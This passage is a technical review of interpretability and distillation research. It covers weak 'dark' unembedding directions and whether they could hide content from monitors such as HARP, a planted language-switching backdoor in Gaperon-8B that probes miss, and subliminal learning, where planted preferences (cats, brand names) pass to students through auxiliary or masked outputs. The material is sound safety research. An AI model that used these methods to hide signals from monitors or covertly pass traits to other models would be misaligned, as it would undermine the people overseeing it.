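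Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. They gave models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", then asked them to complete the same sentence. When they switched off 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, the model changed a small share of its answers to match the prompt. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% when the researchers switched off random neurons.

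Disturbing the whole dark band in the middle layers has much larger effects. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models random 64-token sequences, each repeated once, and swapped the dark parts between sequences in four consecutive layers. They left the first token alone so that attention sinks could not explain the results. Qwen3-8B normally copies the repeated half almost perfectly, but it lost nearly all of this ability when the swaps were made at a wide range of early and middle layers. Swapping a band from the middle of the spectrum, chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text, left copying largely intact.

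They then used passages containing a planted false claim and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the true one. The table shows the results of shuffling the dark band between positions in layers 20 to 23.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Middle band shuffled | Dark band shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer from the passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
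| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities from memory | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer from the passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities from memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen3-8B, the dark band clearly matters for using the passage but hardly for recalling facts. Llama shows a much weaker effect in the same direction. These results revise Cancedda's conclusion without contradicting the earlier measurements. Average loss on ordinary text barely changed in most of Kuleshova and colleagues' swaps too, so a model can lose a specific ability with little change in its average loss.

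### How weak are the weakest directions?

The output head responds to most of these directions more than the word "dark" suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, analysed ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In the weakest 5% of directions, the mean squared singular value was 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions. A typical step in that band therefore moves the logits 56 to 64% as far as an average step does (the square roots of those ratios).

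Xu replaced the part of the final vector in this band with its average over other documents, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. The most likely token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, against 10 to 29% for the random changes. As in the toy example, this happens because the vocabulary as a whole varies little along the weakest band, but the two leading candidates differ more. The band contains 5% of the directions and several times that share of the difference between the two candidates' output rows. A tenth of the documents account for most of the extra loss. Xu held the scale of the normalisation fixed, so this is a direct effect on the logits, separate from the effect entropy neurons have through rescaling.

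This result weakens a claim behind *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in a model's output. *HARP* divides the hidden state into a "semantic" part that the output head reads and a "reasoning" part that it filters out. Formally, the reasoning part contains only directions with a singular value of exactly zero, but in practice the method uses the weakest 5%. When Xu removed those directions in Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely token stayed the same in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. A monitor that checks the full probabilities would therefore often detect a large change in these directions.

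Rounding can hide only directions much weaker than the rest of the band. Xu found two of these in Qwen3-8B, three in Qwen3-1.7B and none in the other eight models. They exist because the learned weights of the final normalisation almost erase a few coordinates before the output head reads them, so a padding row would need very large weights to recover those coordinates. Rounding also hides less with a real vocabulary than in the toy model, because a shift too small to change most logits still pushes some of the 150,000 or so across a rounding boundary. An auditor who fits all the logits together can often recover the shift, so unused logits are redundant in all but a few cases.

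The actual padding rows in Xu's models had a mean probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a logit about 15 or more below that of a near-certain top token. None was the most likely token in any document.

### A trigger that language probes miss

A monitor that looks for the wrong feature can also miss a signal, even one the output head reads strongly. The clearest example is Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that three Latin words (nine tokens) make it switch from English to French 98.9% of the time.

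*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the signal through the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place, then copied one internal value from the first run into the second. They measured how much that value contributed by the share of the difference between French and English logits that it restored.

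In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger into the last position of the prompt, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In layer 31, a block of neurons converts it into higher logits for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, replacing the last position's vector in a triggered run. Using common English words instead of noise for the replacement removed about 95% of the effect at each layer they tested.

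They also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. But they classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26 and as French only at the end, even though patching showed that the signal was present throughout. This is probably because the probes had learned to recognise French text, whereas a triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words. A probe trained on triggered prompts might find the signal, but an auditor with such prompts would already know the trigger.

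Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (perpendicular) to the model's natural French–English direction. This is less certain than the probe result, because their sentence pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, there was no stable direction to compare the signal with.

Three months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the trigger uses the same components the model ordinarily uses for language. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for natural French, then did the same for a second trigger that produces German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists. It was 0.33 for French (5 of 15) and 0.43 for German (6 of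 14), compared with less than 0.01 by chance.

The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different stages. The French heads with the clearest overlap are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. The signal can pass through the earlier layers in an unfamiliar form, then reach the output through the same components as natural French. The studies do differ on which late components matter most, since Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the neurons in layer 31. Removing the shared heads also had little effect on the 8B model's French, which suggests that the model has other ways to produce it.

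Gaperon-8B is the nearest known case to concealment, but it does not show that models hide information in weak directions. Its developers planted the trigger, and nothing in the model's training is known to have rewarded evading a probe. Kulumba and colleagues did not compare the trigger signal with the weak directions of the output head, so the signal may well lie in strong ones. An experiment on concealment would have to locate the hidden content in the weak band, show that a monitor fails to detect it, and show that removing the band stops it. The content would also have to become visible in the logits before it could change the text, as the trigger signal does in layer 31.

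## Can one network teach another through outputs nobody uses?

The clearest evidence that distillation can pass on a skill through unused outputs comes from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has a few auxiliary logits, which stand in for a language model's padding outputs.

### The digit experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in 2026. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two layers of 256 units each, and computes 13 logits from the resulting hidden state. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9 and three are auxiliary. The procedure is as follows:

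1. Create a network with random weights and copy it. One copy will be the teacher and the other the student.
2. Train the teacher on labelled digits, with a loss that includes only the ten digit logits.
3. Feed the trained teacher images of random noise and record its three auxiliary logits for each.
4. Train the student to produce the same three numbers for the same noise images. It gets no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit logits.
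5. Test the student's ten digit logits on real digits.

Guessing would give 10%. The student got more than 50% right, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

The teacher's auxiliary rows get no gradient in step 2, so they keep their random starting values, like padding rows that the software cuts off before the softmax. The auxiliary logits still change, because training changes the hidden state they are computed from. In step 4, the student's digit rows get no gradient either, so they are still random when the test begins. Any improvement must therefore come from the hidden layers, which now produce hidden states that these random rows map to the correct digits. This is possible because the teacher began with the same ten rows and its hidden layers adapted to them.

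### Why the student's first step helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the start of this process. In the theorem, teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own task, and the student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's output on any input. The student's step never points away from the teacher's.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, give a short proof for the digit network. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights. For a given noise image, let $J$ be the matrix of sensitivities, which lists how much each auxiliary logit changes when each weight changes. The teacher's auxiliary logits then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its first step is

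$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and the dot product of the two steps is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

It is zero only if the teacher's training left the auxiliary logits for that image unchanged.

Suppose a network has two weights and one auxiliary logit, and the teacher's training changed the weights by $(3, -1)$. On one noise image, the logit's sensitivities to the two weights are 1 and 2, so the teacher's logit has risen by $3 - 2 = 1$. The student receives only that number, and its step is $(1, 2)$. This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the step's dot product with $(3, -1)$ is still positive, at 1. On another noise image, the sensitivities are 1 and −1, the teacher's logit has risen by 4, and the student's step is $(4, -4)$. The two steps sum to $(5, -2)$, which is almost parallel to the teacher's change.

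The teacher's step was a gradient step on the digit loss. A small student step that has a positive dot product with the teacher's step therefore also lowers that loss, even though the student was never trained on digits.

Identical starting weights matter for two reasons. They make the teacher's training the only source of the gap between the two networks' outputs. They also put the same $J$ on both sides of the product. With two different networks, the product would be $J_S^\top J_T$, and the student's update could either align with the teacher's or oppose it.

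The theorem covers only the first step of distillation, which in practice takes hundreds. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested what happens when the teacher moves further from its starting point, using quantum networks and a classical network with six auxiliary logits. As they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy rose and then fell. A teacher that has barely moved gives a weak signal. But once it has moved far, the sensitivities at the starting point no longer describe its outputs well, and many different changes to the student's weights can reproduce the same auxiliary logits.

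### Why a tiny alignment is enough

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. At every training step, they compared the student's distillation gradient, which comes from matching the auxiliary logits, with its trait gradient, which comes from the digit loss on 10,000 labelled images. They used the trait gradient only for measurement. The student's mean accuracy was 55.28%, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The dot product of the two gradients was positive in 78% of steps, but the gradients were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of only 0.0075.

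The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The measured alignment is larger and, more importantly, usually has the same sign. Kitkana and Arora's settings imply about 295 training steps. If every step had length one and the direction that helps with digits stayed fixed, a steady cosine of 0.0075 would add up to a movement of 2.2 in that direction. Cosines of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.13. The true figures will differ, because the helpful direction changes during training and the optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients. They also found that the alignment was highest early in training, when the digit loss fell fastest.

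To test whether the alignment causes the transfer, they removed it by subtracting the distillation gradient's component along the trait gradient whenever the dot product of the two was positive. Mean accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. The subtraction barely slows distillation because it reduces first-order progress by only the square of the cosine between the gradients, or about 0.006% for a cosine of 0.0075.

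The test is somewhat lopsided because Kitkana and Arora removed the component when it helped with digits but kept it when it hurt, and the digit loss ended up clearly higher than in the normal runs. Removing it in both cases would be fairer and might leave accuracy a little above chance. The result is still strong evidence that a very small part of the gradient carries the skill. It does not provide a ready defence, because computing the trait gradient requires knowing the trait and having labelled examples of it.

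They also tried liminal training, a method that Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues proposed in 2025 and reported to work in small language models. It penalizes the student for moving away from its original outputs, with a penalty that is at full strength early in training and then fades to zero. In the digit network, it reduced mean accuracy only to 48.97%. The penalty weakened the alignment during the first of five passes through the data, but the student caught up as the penalty faded.

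Adding one fixed vector to the hidden layers does not seem to explain the digit result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that training only the biases (a constant added to each unit), with the weight matrices frozen, left the student's accuracy close to 10%. The same paper attributes transfer between language models to such a vector, which pushes the hidden state in the same direction on every input, so the two cases may work differently.

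### From auxiliary logits to digit logits

The theorem describes movement in weight space. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how matching the auxiliary logits changes the digit logits. In simplified form, let $W_d$ hold the ten digit rows and $W_a$ the auxiliary rows. Let $G_x$ be the sensitivity of the hidden state to the hidden-layer weights for a digit image $x$, and $G_u$ the same for a noise image $u$.

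1. The teacher takes a gradient step on $x$. Its error $e$ is its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right digit, 0 for the others), and its weights change by $-\eta_T G_x^\top W_d^\top e$.
2. This changes its auxiliary logits for $u$ by $W_a G_u$ times that amount.
3. The student's step towards those logits multiplies the difference by $\eta\, G_u^\top W_a^\top$.
4. The step changes the student's digit logits for $x$ by $W_d G_x$ times the result.

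Put together, the change in the student's digit logits is

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top e, \qquad M = W_d\, G_x G_u^\top\, W_a^\top$$

Each entry of $M$ connects one digit logit on the digit image with one auxiliary logit on the noise image. Because teacher and student have the same starting weights, the same matrix appears twice, once transposed, and this makes the product symmetric. The digit loss changes by about

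$$e \cdot \Delta z = -\eta\,\eta_T\, \lVert M^\top e \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

so to first order the step can't make the student worse on that image.

The number of auxiliary logits limits the directions in which the digit logits can move, because $M$ has one column for each auxiliary logit. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, the student gives each a probability of one third, and a single auxiliary logit has the column $(2, -1, -1)$. Up to a common scale factor, the digit logits move by $(4, -2, -2)$ if the right answer is A, which correctly favors A, and by $(-2, 1, 1)$ if it is B. In the second case the loss falls, but B and C rise equally, so the update doesn't separate them. A second auxiliary logit with the column $(0, 1, -1)$ would add $(0, 1, -1)$ to that update and put B ahead.

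The simple formula holds for one digit image, one noise image and one training step by each network. For longer training, Li and colleagues split the update into this helpful term and two others, which come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's training on other digit images. They assume, but do not prove, that the other two act as noise that averages out. This assumption is consistent with the weak but mostly positive alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured.

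Li and colleagues tested the explanation on a smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary logits. The teacher reached 96.4%.

| Student | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, normal distillation | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, no training | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Hidden layers frozen, auxiliary rows trained | 8.37% |
| Both sets of output rows frozen, hidden layers trained | 73.11% |

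The last row is the most informative. The student learns almost as well when only its hidden layers can change, so the skill passes through them. The result with frozen hidden layers adds little, because nothing that affects that student's digit logits can change, so it has to score exactly the same as the untrained student.

### How many outputs, and which inputs?

When Li and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary logits from 1 to 100, accuracy rose steeply at first, then levelled off at 5 to 10 logits, reaching only about 83%, well short of the teacher's. They conclude that recognising MNIST digits takes only a few independent features. The plateau may also have a simpler cause. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, and ten logits have nine independent differences, so in the formula above a tenth auxiliary logit can't add anything useful.

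The limit applies to each noise image separately. Each image activates different hidden units and gives a different $M$, so even a single auxiliary logit can supply many patterns during training. Brockers and colleagues trained students on one auxiliary logit and reached about 83% when they used enough noise images. But with only 1,000 noise images in each pass, adding more logits stopped helping at about 29%. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a small number of unused outputs is harmless.

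The amount of skill transferred also depends on the type of input. In Li and colleagues' tests, uniform and Gaussian noise transferred the most, real digit images less, and digits with shuffled pixels or a constant grey image less still. They attribute this to noise activating many hidden units, while a narrow set of images may leave the product $G_x G_u^\top$ close to zero. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) varied the mixture of noise while keeping its overall strength constant, and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. A score called coverage, which compares the student's first update with the teacher's movement, predicted the rise before training.

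No single kind of noise works best. With high-frequency noise, Madl's student reached 82.5%, probably because recognising digits depends on their edges. Madl had expected this noise to work badly because digits are smooth shapes. Brockers and colleagues had to use smoothly varying noise for a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters) because independent random pixels did not reliably activate its features.

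These choices largely explain why the published accuracies differ so much.

| Study | Hidden layers | Auxiliary logits | Noise images per pass | Loss | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitkana and Arora | 2 of 256 units | 3 | 60,000 | Probabilities (KL divergence) | 55% on average |
| Li and colleagues | 1 of 100 units | 20 | Not stated | Squared error | 75% |
| Brockers and colleagues | 2 of 256 units | 1 | Many | Squared error | About 83% at best |
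| Brockers and colleagues | 2 of 256 units | Many | 1,000 | Squared error | About 29% at best |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Kitkana and Arora applied it to a softmax over the three auxiliary logits alone, which discards their common level and leaves two independent numbers per image. Li and colleagues' student had to match 20. Chance also strongly affects the results. Kitkana and Arora's runs ranged from 26% to 76% with identical settings, so a 20-point gap between two papers is weak evidence that one method transfers more than the other.

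### Which parts of the networks have to match?

Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite because their student with different starting weights scored no better than chance. But they redrew all of that student's weights at once, while Brockers and colleagues redrew one part of the network at a time and averaged the results over 20 seeds.

New random weights in the hidden layers weakened the transfer, but enough auxiliary logits restored it. Transfer occurred even when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network. New auxiliary rows severely disrupted it. With new digit rows, accuracy stayed at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary logits.

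The theorem can't explain transfer into hidden layers that started out different, but the auxiliary outputs offer a more direct explanation. Each one is a fixed measurement of the hidden state. If a student reproduces enough of these measurements on enough noise images, its hidden states have to become similar to the teacher's, so digit rows that suit the teacher will also work for the student. Transfer is easier when all the starting weights are identical, but only the output rows have to match.

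Matching rows are not always enough for transfer. Students with a much wider first hidden layer than the teacher's tended to fit the noise images without learning anything general. When Brockers and colleagues made the hidden state itself very large in both networks, transfer collapsed even with identical starting weights, mainly because the student's auxiliary rows drifted during training. Freezing those rows made the decline much slower. Language models have hidden states with thousands of dimensions, but they differ from this network in too many ways to assume that transfer would also collapse in them.

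Evidence from language models also suggests that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences passed between small models through number sequences even when the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order. The effect was far weaker than between identical models. Only 19% of students that differed from their teacher in these ways beat every control, compared with 97% of identical ones, and their median gain was 0.8 percentage points instead of 35.

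This suggests that padding rows are riskiest when the student and teacher come from the same base model, since they then start with the same output rows. That is an inference from small networks, and nobody appears to have tested it with real padding.

### A few hidden dimensions of a language model

Li and colleagues also ran three experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Their teacher was the same model with a hidden instruction to love cats. They fine-tuned a fresh copy without the instruction on up to 10,000 number sequences that the teacher produced. This student then named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

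The second experiment trained the student to match the teacher's final hidden state directly, but only in $k$ of its 3,584 dimensions, chosen at random.

| Dimensions matched | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50 to 63% |
| 500 | About 88% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 90.1% |

This is mathematically the same as adding $k$ auxiliary logits, each copying one number from the hidden state. The experiment therefore shows that a few artificial outputs can pass on a preference in a large model. It doesn't test the model's real output rows, because the student never has to match a vocabulary logit. The teacher's weights also hadn't changed, so there was no $\Delta_T$ for the theorem to apply to. The student learned to imitate the effect of an instruction. If that effect is roughly a fixed shift of the hidden state, as the steering-vector account suggests, it would show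 up in most dimensions, and a few would be enough to reveal it.

The third experiment returned to training on text and changed the prompts the teacher answered. Number prompts gave 90.8% cat answers, prompts made of random words 63.1%, and medical questions 34.3%. Li and colleagues think this supports their view that varied inputs transfer more. However, the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so the number of distinct prompts may matter more than their subject. The theory also doesn't explain why number sequences worked better than random words.

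### Does a large vocabulary pass everything through?

In a language model, the whole output head takes the place of the auxiliary rows. Li and colleagues argue that a vocabulary much larger than the hidden state removes the bottleneck completely. With very many random rows, the matrix in the middle of their formula, $W_a^\top W_a$, is close to a multiple of the identity, so it treats every direction of the hidden state nearly equally. They call the vocabulary head a "lossless pass-through filter".

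They are right that the number of rows is no longer a limit, since a normal head has more than enough independent rows to determine the hidden state. The claim of equal treatment is less secure because trained rows aren't random. For a random head with the dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B, random-matrix theory predicts that almost every squared singular value will be between 0.76 and 1.27 times the average. In the trained heads that Xu measured, the weakest 5% of directions averaged only 0.31 to 0.41 on the same scale.

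The assumption of randomness describes most directions in GPT-2's output head well, but not the strongest ones. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analysed the model's token embeddings, which also serve as its output head, after subtracting their average. Roughly 10 to 30 directions were much stronger than the rest, which closely followed the prediction for a random matrix.

Training choices also affect how far a head departs from randomness. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and calculated each output head's effective rank, which is 100% when all directions are equally strong. Among models with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Larger batches raised it, and weaker weight decay lowered it substantially.

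An output head with uneven singular values slows transfer in some directions of the hidden state but doesn't block it. When a student matches raw logits by squared error, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of the head's singular value for that direction. The weakest 5% of directions would therefore transfer at roughly a third of the average speed.

The choice of loss makes a bigger difference. Distillation often compares probabilities instead of raw logits, and Madl gives the matrix that then enters the formula. For a language model's head $W$, the middle term becomes

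$$W^\top \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W$$

where $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each token's own entry in the bracket is $p_i(1 - p_i)$. For a token with a probability of one third this is 0.22, but for a padding output 30 below a near-certain top token it is about $10^{-13}$. At any one position, then, mostly the few likely tokens carry the signal, and a large vocabulary doesn't act like a large number of equal outputs.

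*Lost in Backpropagation* reports that the output head removes 95 to 99% of the gradient's length between the logits and the hidden state in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. These figures are for ordinary next-token training, in which most of the gradient is toward logit changes that no hidden state could produce. If student and teacher have the same output head, their logits differ by $W(h_T - h_S)$, which a change in the student's hidden state can produce exactly. With squared error on raw logits, none of the gradient is lost in this way, so the figures do not refute the pass-through claim.

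The same distinction limits what the digit experiment implies for padding. Its auxiliary logits either had their own softmax or entered a squared error directly, so they never competed with the ten digit logits. A language model's padding logits would have comparable influence if a developer distilled raw logits by squared error and forgot to drop the padding, because each padding logit would count as much as an ordinary token's logit. With a loss based on probabilities over the full vocabulary, very unlikely padding outputs would contribute almost nothing, and any hidden transfer would have to come from the ordinary tokens.

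## If a token is left out of training, can its influence still pass to a language model?

A token left out of training can still influence a language model, at least when the token is an ordinary word. Madl trained teachers to favour one word and left that word out of the students' training, but the students came to favour it anyway. The preference reached them through other tokens with similar output rows. Madl also ran the closest available test of truly unused outputs in a language model, which replaced the vocabulary with random auxiliary logits, and found that much less passed through them.

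### Leaving out the word "seven"

Most experiments used Pythia-410M, which has an untied head, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has a tied one. Each teacher was a copy of the base model, fine-tuned to give a higher probability to one token, such as "seven" or "owl". Madl stopped the fine-tuning early so the teacher could still write fluently. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on prompts made of random tokens. The loss left the chosen token out of both the teacher's and the student's distributions, so no gradient pushed its logit up or down directly.

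On new, neutral prompts, Pythia's probability for the masked token still rose from about 0.00007 to a mean of 0.51 across five teachers. Qwen's rose to a mean of 0.62 across three.

A masked token is a normal token left out of one training run. "Seven" is a common word with a well-trained output row, and the student can read and write it throughout the run. A dormant padding row has had no such training, so we can conclude little about padding from these results until we know how the preference passes to the student.

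The averages also come from tokens that Madl chose. In a fairer sample of 50 tokens per model, picked by frequency and word form, the student's probability rose above 0.30 for only 14% of tokens in Pythia-1B and 40% in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The effect doesn't depend on random prompts or on seeing the teacher's full probabilities. The rise was 0.15 on natural text from which Madl had deleted the token, compared with 0.49 on random tokens. When the student saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position, again excluding the masked one, it still reached 0.51.

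### Why similar rows rise together

Suppose a toy output head has three rows, for the tokens "seven", "eight" and "table", and the student's hidden state is $(1, 0)$. Fine-tuning has moved the teacher's hidden state to $(1, 1)$, which gives "seven" a probability of 58% and makes "eight" and "table" equally likely. The student isn't trained on the probability of "seven", but it is trained to make "eight" and "table" equally likely. Gradient descent moves its hidden state along the difference between those two tokens' rows, $(-2, 2)$, until it reaches $(0.5, 0.5)$.

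| Word | Output row | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven (masked) | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 11% | 45% |
| eight | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 11% | 27% |
| table | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 79% | 27% |

"Seven" has become the likeliest word, although its row hasn't changed and the loss ignored it. If the hidden state moves by $\Delta h$ and the head stays fixed, the logit of any token $\tau$ changes by

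$$\Delta z_\tau = w_\tau \cdot \Delta h$$

whether or not the loss includes that token. Training that raises "eight" will therefore usually raise a word with a similar row. Researchers call such tokens entangled.

When "seven" was masked in Pythia, the logits of "eight", "nine" and "six" rose most. When "owl" was masked, the tokens whose logits rose most included other spellings of "owl" and the word "eagle". Across the rest of the vocabulary, the rank correlation between a token's similarity to the masked token and the rise in its logit was 0.44.

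Madl also reports that a single direction of hidden-state movement explains 99.5% of the variation in these rises, and concludes that the student has in effect learned one steering vector (a fixed vector added to the hidden state). That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction is the average movement of the hidden state. With a fixed head, the average change in the logits necessarily equals the head times that movement, so the fit mostly shows that the head barely changed.

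### Testing whether the neighbours are the carrier

A correlation can't show that the neighbouring rows cause the transfer, so Madl intervened on them in several ways. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M.

| Intervention | Student's probability for the masked token |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| Make its output row orthogonal to its neighbours' rows | Below 0.001 |
| Make its output row orthogonal to as many random directions | About 0.5 |
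| Mask its 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbours as well | 0.33, 0.21, 0.03 |
| Mask as many random tokens of similar frequency | 0.49 each time |
| Freeze the output head during training | 0.54 |
| Use no trained teacher, but add a total probability of 0.2 or 0.4 to the neighbours in the training target | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Add the same probability to random tokens of similar frequency | At most 0.0002 |

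For the second row, Madl edited the finished student, subtracting from the masked token's output row every component along its neighbours' rows. The edit left the model's predictions on neutral text intact, and a student trained openly on the token still gave it a probability of 0.93 after it. In Pythia-6.9B, where Madl tried one token, the same edit cut the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

The edit also shortens the token's row. In the toy model, removing the direction of "eight" from $(1, 3)$ leaves $(-0.4, 0.2)$, which is only a seventh as long, and the student's probability for "seven" falls from 45% to 9%. The shorter length could contribute to this fall, because a short row is less able to produce a high logit in any direction. Madl acknowledges the problem and relies on other tests to rule it out. In one of them, adding probability to the neighbours installs the preference without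 changing the masked token's row.

In another test, Madl trained one student and then tried different rows for the masked token. This was possible because the loss ignores that token, so its row has no influence on how the student's hidden layers change. Rows with random directions and rows from unrelated tokens produced no measurable transfer. Across 27 rows, the logit rose more when the row was more similar to the original neighbours (rank correlation 0.73). A padding row that still has its random starting values is much like the rows with random directions, so a preference for "seven" should not raise its logit much either.

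Masking the neighbours is the most direct test of which tokens carry the signal, but it was run only once. A related experiment supports the result. When the target kept the teacher's logits only for the neighbours and used the base model's logits for everything else, the student still reached 0.44 instead of 0.49. The frozen-head result shows that the learning happens in the hidden layers and that the head only has to convert changes in their output into logits.

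### Brand names and unrelated students

A teacher model can still raise a student's probability for a name that has been deleted from the training targets. Madl tested this with ten single-token brand names, leaving each one out of the loss. The student's probability for the brand averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. When the students generated text freely from 28 neutral prompts, the brand appeared every time, while it never appeared in the base model's text. For names longer than one token, only the first token transferred.

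These preferences were all planted for the experiment. In a more natural test, Madl used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model that uses words such as "always" and "usually" more than its base model does. When one such word was removed from both the loss and the text, a new student's probability for it rose to only 1.7 times the base model's. The mechanism also works with an ordinary chat model as the teacher, but the effect is much smaller.

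Masked-token transfer doesn't weaken when student and teacher start from different weights, unlike transfer in the digit network. Madl first used a student based on Pythia-410M-deduped, a sibling model trained on deduplicated text. In all eight settings, it acquired the preference at least as well as a student with the teacher's own starting weights. The paper describes the sibling's random seed as the same in one place and new in another, so it is unclear how much the two models differed at the start of pretraining. A student based on RedPajama-INCITE-3B is a better test because that model differs from Pythia in data, seed, architecture and size and shares only the tokenizer. It averaged 0.58 over twelve tokens, compared with 0.53 for a student from the teacher's own base.

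This is probably because separate training runs produce similar neighbourhoods. Madl compared the 40 nearest neighbours of the same token in Pythia and in its sibling, and the Jaccard index averaged 0.66, or about 32 shared neighbours out of 40. Between Pythia and RedPajama it was 0.68. "Seven" ends up near "eight" in both models because people use the two words in similar ways. Word use does not make padding rows similar across training runs, so an unrelated student would probably not inherit a preference through padding in this way.

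### Sending the signal through random outputs

Madl's relocation test removed the vocabulary from distillation altogether. It applies the design of the digit experiment to a pretrained language model:

1. Fine-tune a teacher to favour one token while its output head stays frozen, so that only the hidden layers can change.
2. Attach a second head made of random, frozen rows that correspond to no tokens, and record its logits on random prompts.
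3. Train a student to match only these auxiliary logits.
4. Measure the student's probability for the favoured token through its ordinary head.

Madl repeated this with sixteen random heads, each time comparing a student that had the teacher's starting weights with a student from a different base model.

| What the student matched | Same base as the teacher | Different base |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen random heads, on average | 0.048 | 0.016 |
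| Ordinary vocabulary | 0.53 | 0.63 |

With each of the sixteen heads, the student with the shared base acquired more of the preference. If the base made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 65,536. Students trained to match random targets acquired none of the preference, so the effect depends on information from the teacher, not just on training on auxiliary logits.

The first-order calculation for the digit network explains why the sign is so consistent. With shared starting weights, the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the random rows are, so a new head changes the size of the push but can't reverse it. With a different base, this is no longer guaranteed.

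The student from the different base did learn its assigned task, cutting its error on the auxiliary logits by 87%, compared with 97% for the other student. But its ordinary output rows came from another pretraining run, so a hidden state that gives the right auxiliary logits need not make the same word more likely. This is consistent with Brockers and colleagues' results in the digit network, where students with new digit rows stayed at chance however many auxiliary logits they matched.

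**Why the transfer is small.** Matching the logits for "eight" and "nine" pushes the hidden state almost straight towards "seven", whereas matching those from random rows pushes it in directions with no particular relation to "seven". A large pretrained model can also reproduce a set of logits on random prompts through many different weight changes, most of which have little effect on "seven" on ordinary prompts. Madl's measurements support this explanation. Heads that made the student's first update point more nearly in the teacher's direction tended to transfer more. The rank correlation was 0.53, but with only sixteen heads the 95% interval is wide, from 0.07 to 0.83.

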